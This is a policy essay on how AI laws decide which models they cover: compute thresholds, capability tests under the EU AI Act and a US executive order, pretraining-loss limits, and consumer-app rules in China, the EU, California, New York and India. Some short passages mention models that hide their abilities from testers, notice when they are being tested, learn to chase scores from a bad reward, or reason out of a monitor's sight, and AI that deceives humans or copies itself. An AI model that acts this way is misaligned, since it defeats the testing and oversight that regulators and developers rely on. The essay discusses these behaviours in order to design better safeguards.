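Particular skills improve less smoothly with compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of early versions of GPT-3. The smaller versions got almost nothing right on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to scoring that gives no credit for nearly right answers. Either way, regulators cannot use a scaling curve to determine how much compute makes a model useful to someone building a weapon.

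### The case against

Dean Ball argued against compute thresholds in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in 2024, before his work with Ramakrishnan on entity triggers. He compared the thresholds with American banking law, which regulates banks more strictly as they grow. Banks want to grow anyway, so most will not shrink to escape the rules. But compute is a cost that AI companies are always trying to reduce, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

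Ball cited a model from the company Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with roughly one eighteenth as many parameters, based on outside estimates of GPT-4's size. He also described how the Japanese company Sakana AI had merged existing open models into a better one with very little new training.

Ball concluded from this that legislators face a dilemma. If they keep raising the threshold to match the largest models, the law will cover only a few big companies, while smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. If they leave it unchanged, the law will eventually cover much of the industry. Ball thought the first option would do little for safety, because the big companies already tested their models. That part of his argument is now less convincing than the rest, because voluntary testing gives outsiders no right to see the results.

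Transformer's essay accepts the first option and recommends testing models above the threshold, then raising the threshold if they turn out to be safe. The two authors disagree more about the rule's purpose than about compute. A rising threshold can alert a government when a dangerous capability first appears in the largest models, but it can't do much a year or two later, when many smaller developers have the same capability. The essay doesn't address that later problem.

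Another objection is that a model can gain ability after training by using more compute at inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes repeated attempts. These figures are illustrative, not measured. Ansari still considers training compute useful for selecting models that need more scrutiny, which is also how its defenders want to use it. Transformer's suggested repairs include counting inference compute, or covering any model that performs as well as those above the threshold, though the essay calls the second option "a bit of a fudge".

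### How well compute follows capability now

Defenders of compute thresholds wrote in 2024 that the most capable language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities. Kaplan credited rapid algorithmic progress and said that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high.

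The figure includes reinforcement learning. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified that the figure covers training after pre-training. The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the post, thought that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, might have used more. Anthropic has not given a figure for each model.

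The disclosure exposes a serious gap in California's SB 53. If even one of Anthropic's training runs exceeded 10^26, the company is a frontier developer and must meet the law's company-wide duties. But SB 53 requires a transparency report only for models above the threshold. If a Claude model advanced the frontier but stayed below the threshold, Anthropic would not have to publish a report on it. The law would not cover a competitor that kept every model below 10^26, however capable those models were.

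The disclosure also weakens Sacks's objection to a threshold of 10^25. He compared it with leading models at 10^27, but the Claude models that Kaplan described used at most ten times the threshold. Some may have been quite close to it, since Kaplan wrote that many used "considerably less" than 10^26.

Compute still matters, and Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But a laboratory uses some of its compute for experiments that improve its methods. A threshold for a single model's training run may not count those experiments, while one based on the laboratory's total research spending would.

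Pre-training loss is one possible replacement for compute. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories use it to set common limits on how fast they advance. A loss threshold would account for better algorithms, which a compute threshold does not. But loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, as the Sonnet models showed. It can also improve without an equal gain in capability. The evaluation organisation METR estimated that OpenAI's loss had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in 2022–2025, while measures of capability had not sped up to match. Companies also measure loss on different datasets, so a legal threshold would need a common dataset.

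### How quickly a fixed threshold becomes outdated

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of many tests on a single scale and estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. If the rate holds, the time for a tenfold fall is:

12 months × log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 15 months

A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would then take 10^25 in early 2028. By the same calculation, a capability that took 10^26 operations in February 2025 would take about 4 × 10^24 now, which is below even the EU threshold.

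The rate at which algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the compute needed falls severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. Older research in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. A LessWrong post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, gives a much higher estimate, based on how little compute later models need to match earlier ones.

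| Yearly fall in compute for the same capability | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|
| About 2.5 times (doubling every nine months) | 30 months |
| 3 times | 25 months |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues) | 15 months |
| 10 times | 12 months |
| 60 times (catching up with earlier models) | 7 months |

A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that it included models such as Grok 3 and Llama, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily improve on them. Without those models, the commenter expected a result closer to earlier research, so the rate in the bottom row is probably too fast for models from the most efficient laboratories. If a fixed threshold is meant to cover a particular dangerous capability, even the slowest rate in the table would make it ten times too high within two and a half years.

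### How many models each threshold will cover

Growing investment pushes more models over a fixed threshold, even though efficient models can stay under it. The research group Epoch AI identifies xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10^26 FLOP. It projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027, and Maldonado cites its projection of more than 200 by 2030. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028.

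These projections could be wrong in either direction. Epoch AI warns that its counts are probably too low once a threshold falls far behind the frontier, because developers publish less about smaller models. But forecasters depend on outside estimates of training compute, and Kaplan's disclosure suggests that some of those have been too high. The threshold will also cover fewer companies than models, since one developer may release several models a year. SB 53's revenue test limits its strictest duties to an even smaller group.

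By 2030, a threshold of 10^26 could cover a couple of hundred models, many of them ordinary by then, and miss newer models that are more capable but were trained with less compute. Heim and Koessler list better algorithms as a reason to lower the threshold, and evidence that the covered models are safe or a growing burden on small firms as reasons to raise it.

Legislators could instead set the threshold at a fraction of the largest training run so far, such as one tenth. The number of covered models would grow more slowly, but a developer would have to know how much compute its competitors had used. Companies rarely publish those figures, so the regulator would have to collect them in confidence and regularly announce an updated threshold.

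If the duty is only to notify the regulator and test the model, Kaplan's disclosure is a reason to choose 10^25 over 10^26. The lower threshold would cover more of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026, though also more harmless ones. Whichever number legislators choose, someone must be able to change it quickly. The European Commission can amend its threshold without a new act when algorithms or hardware improve. In California, the Department of Technology's first recommendations are due in January 2027, and an ordinary bill based on them would probably take effect in January 2028. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, developers would by then need only a sixth as much compute for the same capability.

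## Setting a capability threshold

A capability threshold covers a model because of what it can do, however little compute went into training it. California's threshold misses the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 because they were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, but a capability threshold could cover them. However, someone has to measure capability, and companies can dispute a test result more easily than a count of arithmetic operations. The EU AI Act and the US order of June 2026 both contain rules that depend on capability, though neither sets a score that a model must reach.

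### Turning a dangerous ability into a test

Suppose a legislature wants to prevent AI-assisted attacks on hospitals. A rule for models with "advanced cyber capabilities" would leave companies unsure which models it covers, because explaining how ransomware works and taking over a hospital's network are both cyber capabilities. Drafters could instead name a task, such as breaking into a defended network and taking control for a user with no training in hacking. The test should resemble that task as closely as testers can safely manage, perhaps by letting the model attack a practice network with ordinary defences. A multiple-choice exam on computer security would cost less, but a high mark wouldn't show that a model can break into a network.

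A capability threshold can be relative or absolute. The EU's definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, so the threshold rises as those models improve. That keeps the number of covered models small, but last year's best model is still just as dangerous to a hospital that hasn't updated its defences. An absolute threshold, such as the ability to take over the practice network without expert help, is better suited to catastrophic misuse, provided that someone revises it as defences change.

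Developers know their models best and can switch off the safeguards for a test, but they gain from a low score. Government testers can draw on secret knowledge of real attacks. Independent evaluators have less to gain from either result, though they depend on the developer for access. One workable arrangement is for the developer to run the tests and an outsider to repeat some of them.

When to test a model depends on the harm the test is meant to prevent. A test shortly before release can prevent misuse by customers. A test meant to guard against theft or loss of control has to come during training, or at least before staff use the model in their work.

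A rule also has to cover models that haven't been adequately tested, or developers will benefit from delaying tests. The simplest default is to treat a model as above the threshold until an adequate test shows otherwise. The regulator then needs a deadline too, because its backlog could hold up harmless models for months.

### Designation under the EU AI Act

Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which officials can assess with benchmarks and other technical methods. Training compute above 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that the model has these capabilities. The European Commission can also designate a model below that figure if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts.

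Annex XIII lists the criteria for these decisions:

- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
- reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access
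- the number of registered end users, for which the annex gives no figure

Only benchmarks and evaluations directly measure what a model can do. User counts resemble a channel trigger, so they are a better guide to the risk of large-scale manipulation than to the risk of an attack by one expert. They also include only registered users, so they miss people who download a model without an account. A model used only by the developer's staff has no registered users.

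Having 10,000 business users establishes that a model has high reach, but the Commission still has to decide whether to designate it as a model with systemic risk. Another law that used this figure as an automatic trigger would cover many popular but harmless models.

When a provider notifies the Commission that its model crosses the compute threshold, it can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider must supply the evidence, and if the Commission rejects the argument, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new, detailed and objective reasons. The right to contest a classification makes a rough threshold fairer and gives providers of weak models a reason to test them well.

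The Act also addresses poor testing by letting the Commission do its own evaluation of a model when the provider's information is insufficient. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can fine a provider that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Executive Order 14409 and the August framework

The American approach is narrower and much more secretive. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models. The same agencies had to set the level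 at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm McDermott's summary, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The NSA administers the benchmarks, according to another law firm, Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

The developer of a covered model can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", who get it early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The public may therefore wait longer than 30 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, reports that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials pushed for 14.

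Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the agencies met their 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended or heard about meetings between officials and companies. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, which leaves out open models. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

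A developer therefore has to ask the government whether the framework covers its model, whereas it can usually work this out in advance with a compute threshold. The framework gives companies a process for settling the question with the government while a model is still in development, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. Companies that officials did not invite to the meetings did not receive even the general rules.

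During the 30-day review, the framework limits employees' access to the model, which must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review. The reported wording doesn't specify whether the limit applies to government employees, the developer's employees or both. The order called for rules on insider risk and intellectual property, which suggests that the limit is mainly meant to stop government staff from leaking or copying the model. If it also covers the developer's staff, it briefly restricts the developer's internal use of the model, which would make the framework much more relevant to loss of control.

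Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Late testing is more accurate because the tested model is nearly the same as the one customers will receive. But it doesn't guard against theft or loss of control at the developer before then.

Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out that the order disclaims any power to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements. Conner nevertheless calls the result a de facto licensing system. Companies had reason to cooperate, because in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its two most advanced models.

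| Choice | EU designation | US framework |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | General capabilities that match the most advanced models, or an equivalent impact | Cyber capabilities, with undefined "national security risks" in the reported definition |
| Test | Benchmarks and other evaluations, weighed with size, compute and reach | A classified benchmark |
| Score | None in the Act | Not public |
| Who decides | The European Commission | US officials |
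| Timing | After the provider's notification, or when the Commission acts | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Missing or poor test | The Commission can run its own evaluation and impose fines | No publicly known penalty |

The classified benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was exceptional at biology but mediocre at hacking could fall below the threshold. The phrase "national security risks" may cover such a model, but nobody outside the process can tell.

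### Objections to capability tests

Testing every new model for dangerous abilities would waste a great deal of money. The usual proposal is to filter models by training compute first, though this can miss capable models. Regulators could add a cheap automated test and reserve the expensive tests for models that do well on it. The score that triggers full testing should be low, because missing a dangerous model would do far more harm than running an unnecessary test. A developer could also rely on earlier results for a model that is nearly identical to one it has already tested.

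Results also depend on how hard testers try to draw out a model's abilities, a process researchers call elicitation. A commenter in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, an online forum discussion of that 2024 model, thought the UK's AI institute had received only shallow access to it. Users with more time and better techniques might later find dangerous abilities that the testers missed. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn down or switch off its safety filters.

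A rule can partly meet this objection by requiring people who know the field to spend a minimum number of hours testing a version of the model without safeguards and with some fine-tuning. Even then, the model may have an ability that these testers couldn't find, which is a reason to set the threshold somewhat below the level that would be dangerous. This margin offers less protection if the model deliberately hides what it can do.

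A further complication is that the same model becomes more capable with better tools or more inference compute. Suppose a model succeeds at a break-in 5 percent of the time, and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − 0.95^n

If a model has a 5 percent chance of completing a task in one attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 40 percent in ten independent attempts and over 99 percent in a hundred. A tester who allows one attempt will probably report that the model can't do the task, while a criminal who can make a hundred will almost certainly succeed, as long as failed attempts don't alert the victim. Regulators can test with the tools and budget of a realistic attacker, and require a new test when either improves substantially. Each result also needs an expiry date, because regulators can't foresee every tool that someone will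 build later.

The government has good reasons to keep its test questions secret, since attackers might learn from them and developers could train their models on the answers. But secrecy also prevents companies from showing that a test is faulty, and outside researchers from judging whether the threshold matches the danger. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, criticises the order for relying on broad executive discretion and trying to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also calls for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith".

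A government could avoid most of the secrecy by publishing the abilities it tests, the test conditions and the threshold, while keeping the tasks classified. Students likewise know an exam's syllabus and pass mark without seeing the questions. Independent experts with security clearance could check the tasks, and each developer could receive its own result with reasons and a chance to request a second test.

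A rule that takes account of these objections could use wording like this:

> A model is covered if it completes [task] at least once in [number] attempts when tested without safeguards and with the tools and computing power available to a well-funded criminal group. The developer must test the model before [event] and again after any change likely to improve its performance. Until the regulator accepts a test, the model is covered. The regulator must accept or reject a test within [number] days.

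### The dispute over pretraining loss

A single number that developers could measure cheaply before a model's later training would avoid much of this trouble. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) made OpenAI's case for using pretraining loss as that number. As a model reads a text, it predicts each next token, and its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the correct token. A probability of 40 percent gives a loss of 0.92 on that token, and 50 percent gives 0.69. Perplexity is the same measurement on another scale.

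Pachocki argued that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. Developers could therefore use loss to anticipate abilities that nobody has thought to test, and loss keeps falling after models have reached top scores on ordinary benchmarks. He proposed limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. The passage, which Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, predicts further transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70.

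OpenAI may be close to that range. It measures loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) puts the recent fall in loss at about 0.156 a year, up from 0.022 before February 2026. OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732, so at the recent rate the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months. The trend is uncertain. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI acknowledges its sample is small.

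Kaplan replied for Anthropic in December. He accepted that loss is an excellent research tool but argued against using it alone as a limit, largely because it does not capture reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's published losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The figures below come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed account of the exchange by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

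| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, yet their scores differed by 22 points. For comparison, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored less than 5 points above Fable 5. A rule against training models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Kaplan concluded that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

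Reasoning models explain much of the difference. The methods that OpenAI and others developed around September 2024 let developers match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though its models improved enormously.

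Comparing loss across companies is even harder, because loss is an average per token and companies divide text into tokens differently. If a model's total loss on a passage is 90, the average is 0.90 when the passage has 100 tokens and 0.75 when it has 120. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, so a simple comparison would make its models look closer to a limit than OpenAI's. A regulator could fix this by testing all models on the same texts and dividing each model's total loss by the number of characters.

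Gaming the measure is a more serious concern. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never produces the letter Z. It would give every Z a probability of zero, so its loss would be infinite on any text containing one. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Kaplan observed that customers don't pay for low loss, so a company could worsen the figure at almost no commercial cost. To lower its score on a broad capability index, it would have to make its product worse or lie about the result.

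Kaplan warns about a shift into reinforcement learning partly because one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. He also suspects that smaller models are harder to align. Anthropic's automated audits gave its small Haiku 5.5 a misalignment score of 3.19 and its much larger Fable 5.2 a 2.67, where lower is better. This is weak evidence for his view, because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that models with lower loss can reason more without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan agreed that this was happening but expected the AI systems that monitor them to improve as well.

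Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a loss limit if a reasonable third party enforced it. But they worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, then advance very quickly once someone relaxed or broke it. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A regulator worried about a particular catastrophe would also need tests specific to it, since a broad index can miss exceptional skill in one field.

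Loss can still help decide which models to test. A low loss is good evidence that a model is capable, so it could trigger further tests early in development. But a high loss should never exempt a model from testing, because o3 would have qualified for that exemption.

Kaplan wants independent evaluators inside the companies to verify such measurements on unreleased models. Those evaluators may not be free to publish what they find. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators had found most informative about how far AI was accelerating the company's research, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers. A law that based its threshold on these measurements would have to give the regulator a right to see the evidence, even when the public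 cannot.

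## Writing rules for consumer apps and public services

A rule that applies when a company opens a chatbot to the public doesn't require a classified benchmark or an estimate of training compute, because anyone can see when that happens. China used this trigger in its main rule for generative AI in 2023. The European Union, California and New York have also used triggers based on who can use a service, how many people use it or what it offers them, and India did so for two weeks.

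### China's Interim Measures

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 2 covers the use of generative AI "to provide services to the public in the [mainland] PRC" (AGORA translation, 2023). It exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology but "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public". The law firm Han Kun (2023) read this as excluding research and internal applications. A bank whose staff draft reports with a model is therefore exempt, but the Measures apply if it offers the same model to customers as a help-desk chatbot.

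The Measures don't define "the public". A law that uses the phrase should specify whether it covers a trial with a waiting list of two million people, or a service for a university's 50,000 students. One workable definition is that a service is public if anyone can use it after meeting ordinary conditions, such as registering, paying or waiting for a place. The trial would then count as public, but the university's service would not, because only its students can use it.

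Not every public service has to go through the whole approval process. The April 2023 draft required a security assessment before any public launch, according to the Library of Congress (2023). The final Article 17 requires one only for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which must also file their algorithms with the government. The phrase comes from older internet rules, including a 2018 regulation that applied it to forums, blogs, chat groups, live streaming and anything else that lets people express opinions in public or could mobilise them to act. Most general-purpose chatbots go through the process.

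Regulators have since developed a separate filing for generative AI services, which usually works like this:

1. The provider tests its service and writes a safety assessment.
2. It sends the assessment to the provincial cyberspace office, along with its user agreement, its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and its rules for labelling training data.
3. The provincial office checks the documents, tests the service and forwards the application to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator.
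4. The national regulator reviews the application and publishes the name and filing number of each service it accepts.

An app that only calls a filed model through an API can take a shorter route by registering with the local office. By 31 October 2026, providers had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 apps or functions, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. Beijing's city government said in February that it had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

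Three of the services filed in September and October 2026 run on the user's phone. A provider may see little of what people ask such a model, but it still has to file because the requirement applies to services offered to the public, wherever the model runs.

### Later Chinese rules for public services

China has kept adding duties for services that reach the public. Its labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content and hidden labels in the file's metadata. Apps already in service must also display the name and filing number of the model they use, according to the Beijing notice in Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).

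The labelling measures also require app stores to check apps before listing them. A store must ask the developer whether the app generates content with AI and, if so, check its labelling documents. A regulator can then catch many unlabelled apps by supervising a few stores.

Five agencies then announced rules for human-like companions in April 2026, and the rules took effect in July. A December 2025 draft covered services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with the public in China. It would have required a security assessment once a service had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones, among other triggers. The final measures bar providers from passing users' interaction data to third parties, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). They also set security requirements for shutting a service down.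 Most AI rules ignore this stage, though people attached to a companion may be upset when it disappears.

The first phase of a national campaign against AI abuses dealt with more than 14,000 products that broke the rules, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). That is over ten times the number of filed services, which suggests that many small products were never filed, or that their providers ignored their duties after filing.

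### Counting users under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) reserves its strictest duties for very large platforms and search engines. Article 33, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, covers services with at least 45 million "average monthly active recipients of the service in the Union". The Commission must also designate a service before the duties apply to it. If the EU's population changes by 5 percent or more, the Commission must adjust the threshold so that it stays at about a tenth of the population.

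ChatGPT is the only chatbot the European Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act so far. It became a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI must assess and reduce systemic risks, including harm to minors, mental well-being, elections and public security. It must also pay for an independent audit every year, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

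Legislators wrote the DSA before ChatGPT existed, so the Commission had to fit the chatbot into an existing category. It called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web. The user count therefore covers only people who use the search features. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives an average of about 185.6 million monthly users for the six months to 30 September 2026, more than four times the threshold.

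It is not settled whether the duties extend to ordinary conversation. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its messaging. They argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function anyway, as one of the search engine's "related systems". For a smaller company, the choice of category could decide whether the law applies at all. A chatbot with 60 million users in the EU would stay below the threshold if only 30 million of them used its search feature.

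The trigger is also slow. ChatGPT search already averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025. The Commission designated it eleven months later, and the duties will start about four months after that. A delay of more than a year is tolerable for harms that an audit can still reduce, such as poor treatment of minors, but would be far too long for a model that could help someone make a weapon.

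### Companion chatbots in California and New York

American states have regulated companion chatbots according to what they offer users, regardless of how many people use them. California's SB 243 and New York's law on AI companions define these chatbots differently.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Core definition | An AI system with human-like replies that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship | An AI system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user" |
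| Limits | Excludes customer-service bots, some video-game characters and simple voice assistants | The system must remember past sessions, ask unprompted emotional questions and keep up a personal dialogue |
| Reminders that the companion is AI | Every three hours, for users known to be minors | At the start and every three hours, for all users |
| Talk of suicide | The operator needs a protocol for responding | The operator needs a protocol for responding |
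| Enforcement | Injured users can sue | The attorney general can seek penalties |
| In force since | January 2026 | November 2025 |

California's definition is broader than New York's because it uses the word "capable." A general assistant such as ChatGPT can keep a lonely person company for months, even if its developer built it for office work. New York's word "designed" makes it easier for the developer to argue that it never intended a relationship, and the state's three further conditions exclude a chatbot that waits for the user to bring up feelings.

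Both definitions put the duty on whoever operates the companion rather than on the model's developer, which would suit a case like the Chinese dating apps whose fake personas ran on Claude. Neither law depends on the model's skill at biology or hacking, so both can cover a small open model with a convincing personality but do not cover a frontier model that only searches for software flaws.

### India's permission rule

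India briefly tried a much stronger duty. On 1 March 2024, its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent online platforms an advisory requiring the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before a company could make an "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI model available to users on the Indian internet. About a week earlier, ministers had objected to an answer from Google's Gemini about Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

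The advisory defined neither term. Every language model makes mistakes, so a cautious company could have concluded that all of them were unreliable. It also did not explain how to apply for permission, what evidence to provide or how long the government would take to decide. Startup founders protested, and lawyers questioned whether an advisory could create a licensing requirement. Within days, the junior minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar said that the advisory was aimed at large platforms and that startups did not need permission, although the text did not exempt them.

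On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory. The new version dropped the permission requirement and asked companies to label such models as possibly unreliable. Both versions applied to models offered to users in India, but that condition caused little trouble once companies only had to add a label. China's filing requirement is at least as intrusive as India's permission rule would have been, but a company there can find out in advance which documents and tests it needs.

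### What a launch trigger catches and misses

Regulators can find the provider of a public service. An official can download the app, see whose name is on it and try it. The company also knows when the service will launch and can prepare for it. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the public 16 days after the Interim Measures took effect, according to Hogue-Spears in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*.

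App stores give regulators power over developers that have no office in the country. Two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, Apple removed a number of ChatGPT-style apps from its Chinese store. But a store can't block a website, so regulators also need a way to act against services people reach through a browser. Article 20 of the Measures lets the Cyberspace Administration ask other agencies to take "technical measures" against foreign services that break the rules.

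These advantages do not help with a powerful model that the public never gets to use. Suppose a developer sells its strongest model only to 500 drug and security companies for use by their own staff. A rule triggered by public launch would never apply, though a single employee could misuse the model or a thief could steal its weights. Anthropic's releases in the summer of 2026 were close to this. After the American export restrictions, Mythos 5 returned first to approved American organisations, while Fable 5 returned to users worldwide, so such a rule would have covered Fable 5 but not Mythos 5.

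The opposite error, placing heavy requirements on low-risk systems, is more common. China's registration route reduces the burden for apps that call a filed model, but a startup that trains its own small model may need the same filing as the country's strongest chatbot. A user threshold can also subject a harmless app to strict rules just because it is popular. Such companies can afford to label their content, but probably not to spend months testing whether their models could help someone make biological weapons.

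Public launch is therefore a good trigger for rules on labelling, minors and emotional dependence. Regulators can add duties at higher user numbers where the harm grows with the audience, as long as the basic protections apply from the first user, since a companion app with only 5,000 users can still harm a child.

### Whether China's filing also controls the models

Hogue-Spears writes that China's Measures "regulate the service, not the model". A defender of the filing system could reply that it also shapes the models. Article 7 covers pre-training and requires both the data and the foundation models to be lawful. Under Article 19, officials can demand an explanation of the training data and algorithms. If a service produces illegal content, the provider may have to correct the problem through further training. China's January 2023 rules on synthetic media also apply to companies that supply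 the technology behind a service. Those suppliers must file their algorithms if they meet the public-opinion test, according to the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*.

The technical requirements extend further into how models are developed. China's cybersecurity standards committee published the criteria for the safety assessment in 2024, translated in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. Providers had to sample each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5 percent of the content was illegal or harmful. A company that built on someone else's foundation model had to choose one that was already on file. Developers who wanted Chinese app makers as customers therefore had a strong reason to file their models, even if they had no app of their own.

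So the reply is largely right about ordinary content but much weaker on catastrophic risk. The tests cover the 31 risks listed in the 2024 document, including subversion, discrimination, infringement of privacy and theft of trade secrets, but none deals specifically with weapons development or hacking. A provider needs at least 2,000 test questions and must sample 1,000 of them, and the service passes if at least 90 percent of its answers are acceptable. That allows up to 100 bad answers in 1,000, which may be tolerable if they are rude or biased, but even one answer explaining how to make a pathogen more transmissible could be too many.

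Also, the tests run with the service's filters on, so a model could pass by refusing every question about viruses, even if it could help a virologist who got past the filters.

The same document also tells providers to pay attention to graver dangers: long-term risks, including AI that can deceive humans or copy itself, and the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But it sets no test or passing score for any of them. In November 2025 a national standard replaced it, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). The new standard is based on the 2024 document, according to a translator's note from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

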